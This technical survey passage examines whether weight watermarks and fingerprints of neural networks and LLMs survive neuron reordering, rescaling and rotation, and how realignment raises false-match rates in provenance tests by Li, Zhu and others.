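| Signature | Feed-forward neurons reordered | Feed-forward neurons rescaled | Dummy feed-forward neurons added | Matrices inserted in attention | Stream reordered | Stream rotated |
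|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thakur and Khoury | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Singular values of *QK*ᵀ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | one common factor only | no | no | yes | yes |
| Guo and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | with the original model | no |

The singular values of *QK*ᵀ and the watermark of Guo and colleagues survive all changes to feed-forward neurons because neither depends on the feed-forward blocks. HuRef and the centered products do depend on those blocks, but they survive dummy neurons because zero neurons, cliques and splits all leave *W*₁*W*₂ unchanged.

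In a gated block that computes (*s*(*xG*) ⊙ *xU*)*D*, however, an attacker can change the product *UD* without changing the block's output. A neuron with zero gate weights always outputs zero if *s*(0) = 0, which is true of the activation functions these blocks usually use, so the attacker can choose its up weights and outgoing weights freely. A neuron with zero up weights lets the attacker change *GD* in the same way. A verifier can easily find such neurons by their zero weights and delete them before calculating the products.

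## False matches when the verifier may rearrange a model

A verifier who realigns a suspect model looks for the neuron order and scaling that bring it closest to the owner's. This search also improves the fit of unrelated models, because the best of many arrangements nearly always fits better than a random one. A threshold that is safe without realignment can therefore lead the verifier to mistake an unrelated model for a copy.

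### How much matching improves the fit by chance

The table compares the owner's three-neuron network with an unrelated network whose neurons are X, Y and Z. The entries are cosine similarities of incoming weights.

| Owner's neuron | X (2, 1) | Y (−1, 2) | Z (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | 0.99 | −0.14 | −0.80 |
| B (−2, 0) | −0.89 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| C (1, 0) | 0.89 | −0.45 | −0.95 |

In the stored order, the pairs A–X, B–Y and C–Z have an average similarity of 0.16. Across all six orders, the average is 0.01. But the best order, which pairs A with Y, B with Z and C with X, averages 0.57.

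Chance similarities are smaller when neurons have many weights. Suppose two unrelated layers have 64 neurons each, with 576 random weights per neuron. The similarity of two neurons typically differs from zero by 1/√576, or about 0.04, and the best match among 64 candidates reaches about 0.10. An exact copy would have a similarity of 1, so the verifier can still distinguish it from an unrelated neuron.

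The verifier needs a new threshold, though. Without matching, the average similarity over 64 unrelated pairs is usually within about 0.005 of zero. Matching raises it by more than ten times that amount, so under the old threshold two random layers would look like certain copies.

The same problem affects the bit error rate (BER). Realignment brings the extractor's input closer to the owner's weights, which contain the message. If the input and the owner's weights have a correlation of 0.1 and the extractor's sums are roughly normally distributed, each bit is wrong with probability arccos(0.1)/π, or 46.8%, instead of 50%. For a 256-bit message and the BER limit of Aramoon, Chen and Qu, this would raise the chance of a false match from below 0.3% to about 4%.

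### The smallest distance over all rearrangements

Li and colleagues measure this risk with the smallest distance that reordering and positive rescaling can achieve between two weight matrices:

*d*(*W*₁, *W*₂) = min |*M*₁*W*₁*M*₂ − *W*₂|.

The minimum is taken over every *M*₁ that reorders and rescales the layer's neurons and every *M*₂ that does the same to its inputs. If the distance between two independent models is small, a verifier using NeuronMap could mistake one for the other.

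They also derive an upper bound on this distance. From each matrix, they pick the largest positive weight, cross out its row and column, and repeat until every neuron has one chosen weight. The remaining weights form a residual matrix *R*. The printed bound is

*d*(*W*₁, *W*₂) ≤ |*R*₁| · max(*W*₂)/max(*W*₁) + |*R*₂|.

If both residuals are zero, so is the distance. Suppose one layer has neurons with weights (5, 0) and (0, 2), and another has (0, 3) and (4, 0). Swapping the first layer's neurons, then multiplying them by 1.5 and 0.8 in their new order, gives the second layer exactly. Sparse matrices, in which most weights are zero, risk false matches because they can come close to this case.

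However, the printed formula is wrong because it divides by the largest weight in *W*₁, while the proof requires the smallest of the chosen weights. Suppose *W*₁ has rows (10, 1) and (1, 1), *W*₂ has rows (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the distance is the largest sum of absolute differences in a row. The formula gives a bound of 1. To be within 1 of *W*₂, the rearranged *W*₁ would need diagonal weights of at least 9 and other weights of at most 1, so the product of its diagonal weights would be at least 81 times the product of the others. In *W*₁ this ratio is 10, or 1/10 after a swap, and rescaling can't change it. The corrected bound is 10, and the warning about sparse matrices still holds.

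Li and colleagues also cite the bound as a reason to expect large distances between dense matrices. An upper bound can't show that distances are large, so the claim depends on experiments.

### The pruning experiment

Li and colleagues tested sparse matrices on a layer of 75 neurons in an autoencoder. They removed increasing shares of the weights from fine-tuned and fine-pruned versions of the watermarked model. They then used NeuronMap and 100 random probes to align each version with the watermarked model and with an independent model, and measured the remaining distances between the weights.

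After more than 60% of the weights had been pruned, the copy's distances to its true source and to an independent model were indistinguishable, so a verifier relying on them could no longer tell which model the copy came from. The experiment doesn't show how often a watermark extractor would also confuse the two models.

Li and colleagues consider the risk insignificant in practice, because removing 60% of the weights throughout a network lowered accuracy by 55.0% for LeNet and 86.7% for ResNet-34. But they found the ambiguity in a single layer of a different network. An attacker could prune only the marked layer, or retrain the network after pruning to recover accuracy. Some owners also prune their own models, and Lottery Verification is designed for pruned networks.

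### Exact p-values from random initialization

A p-value is the probability that independent models would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Zhu and colleagues calculate it without training any additional models:

1. Measure the similarity between the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle the first model's neurons, together with their outgoing weights, and measure again.
3. Repeat step 2 *T* times.
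4. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as similar as the original, add 1, and divide by *T* + 1.

In the three-neuron example, the unrelated network's stored order is the fourth most similar of the six possible orders, which gives a p-value of 4/6. An unshuffled copy would rank first, with a p-value of 1/6. Larger layers have far more possible orders, so they can give much smaller p-values.

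The method works because a network's initial weights are random and every order of its neurons is equally likely. Common training methods treat all neurons alike, so shuffling the neurons before training has the same effect as shuffling them afterwards. If the second model is independent of the first, the first model's stored order is no more likely than any other to fit it best.

This reasoning requires no assumptions about the second model's training. Two models count as independent if their initial weights were independent, even if they learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. The method would fail if training used a different learning rate for each neuron position.

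With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster test, which matches the two models' neurons by cosine similarity and checks whether matched neurons have similar positions. If neuron *i* matches neuron π(*i*) in a layer of *h* neurons, the rank correlation is

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)).

For independent models, every matching is equally likely, so *r* is usually near 0, while an unshuffled copy gives an *r* near 1. A standard formula converts *r* into a p-value, and Fisher's method combines the p-values from all blocks.

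They applied these tests to 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ in the faster test, including pairs with Llemma, which was trained on another 750 billion tokens. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The test also linked the leaked model Miqu-70B to Llama 2-70B, while two independent models of that size had p-values of 0.54 and 0.57.

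An attacker can defeat both tests by shuffling the neurons, because the tests rely on the stored order. Realigning the copy first doesn't help, because the best match is as good for every shuffled version as it is for the original.

### Comparing two matchings of the same neurons

To test altered copies, Zhu and colleagues match neurons once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then calculate the rank correlation between the two matchings. Choosing the best fit makes the neurons within each matching look more similar, but it doesn't by itself make the two matchings agree.

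This test has no proven error rate. If two independent models learn similar neurons, the gate and up values could both give the same neuron pairs. However, the scores for the 141 independent model pairs were again spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while every related pair scored close to 0.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, with different initial weights and data orders. This is a harder test because the models are as similar as independent models are likely to be.

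| Training tokens | Score from the two matchings |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.027 |

They conclude that the test gives no false matches. But the last score, 0.027, would count as a match at the common 5% limit, and the scores fall at every step. With only one pair of models, this could be chance. It could also mean that models trained on the same data gradually develop matching neurons, so a longer run would be useful. A verifier can set a much stricter limit than 5%, since related models usually score far below 0.027.

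The test can also identify which blocks of a model someone reused. Zhu and colleagues compared all 32 blocks of Llama 3.1-8B with all 28 blocks of Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta made by pruning the larger model. Counting scores below 0.0001 as matches, they found a counterpart for each of the smaller model's 28 blocks. If the scores behave like p-values, 896 comparisons at this threshold would produce about 0.09 false matches on average.

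### Rotations and the number of reorderings

A verifier who may also rotate the residual stream has many more ways to improve the fit between two models. Zhu and colleagues tried to undo an attacker's rotation by finding the rotation that best aligned the two models' weights or activations. They consider this procedure unreliable because it also aligned independent models.

A rotation of a stream with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, about half the number of weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. An embedding matrix with 32,000 tokens has about 131 million entries, so a close fit by chance is much less likely. A verifier could also find the rotation using half the tokens and test it on the other half.

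*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) corrects for the number of possible reorderings. It relates two models' weights by an orthogonal matrix *U* (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and finds the permutation *P* that maximizes the sum of the diagonal entries of *PU*ᵀ. It then calculates the probability that a random *U* would reach that sum for one fixed permutation, and multiplies it by *n*!, the number of permutations.

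For *n* = 4,096, this factor is about 10¹³⁰¹⁹, but the test can still detect a copy. For a random *U* and a fixed permutation, the sum is approximately normal with standard deviation 1, so a sum somewhat above 245 makes the corrected p-value small. An exact reordering gives a sum of 4,096. The correction assumes that unrelated models have no systematic similarities, which may be false if the models were trained on similar text.

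### Choosing unrelated models for comparison

A verifier can estimate the false-match rate by running the whole procedure, including realignment, on unrelated models. These should have the same architecture as the owner's model and similar training data. If 20 unrelated models give no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

Using untrained models takes less compute but is less realistic, because training on similar data can make independent models more alike. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) proposes a test of shared origin based on correlations between two models' responses to random inputs. For about 2,500 pairs of independently initialized models, the correlations closely followed a normal distribution centered at zero.

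*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that a test comparing only outputs classified two Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters as related, although they came from independent training runs. A verifier who compares activations could face the same problem.

### Tests of the recovery methods

The table shows which methods their developers tested on unrelated models. The NeuronMap tests used 20 independent models per network type, all with the same architecture as the marked models.

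| Method | Unrelated models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NeuronMap (Li and colleagues) | 20 for each of six network types | AUC of 1.00 after reordering and rescaling |
| Matching in spiking networks (Riaño and colleagues) | 1 | BER of 53.1% |
| AWM (Zeng and colleagues) | 90 pairs from 20 models | No score above 1.5% |
| Two matchings (Zhu and colleagues) | 141 pairs | Scores spread almost evenly from 0 to 1 |
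| CANON (*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*) | None reported | No false-match rate |

NeuronMap reports no errors on 120 models across its six network types, which puts the false-match rate below about 2.5% if the types have similar rates. The pairs tested for AWM and by Zhu and colleagues share models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate models would.

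The published results for crafted neuron codes and cosine matching come from altered copies of the owner's model. They measure how often a verifier recovers the right neuron order, but not how often an unrelated model would pass the check.

CANON's "false positive" tables cover only genuine watermarked models. Not testing unrelated models matters less for CANON's certificate, because an unrelated layer is very unlikely to match the reference weights within a tight tolerance.

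CANON's fallback check carries more risk. It passes a model if the repair restores a chosen fraction of the matching bits lost in the attack, minus a tolerance. This assumes the suspect is an attacked copy. If the match fell from 100% to 50% and the required fraction were 0.2, with no tolerance, a 60% match would pass. For a 128-bit message, the standard of Aramoon, Chen and Qu requires roughly 63%.
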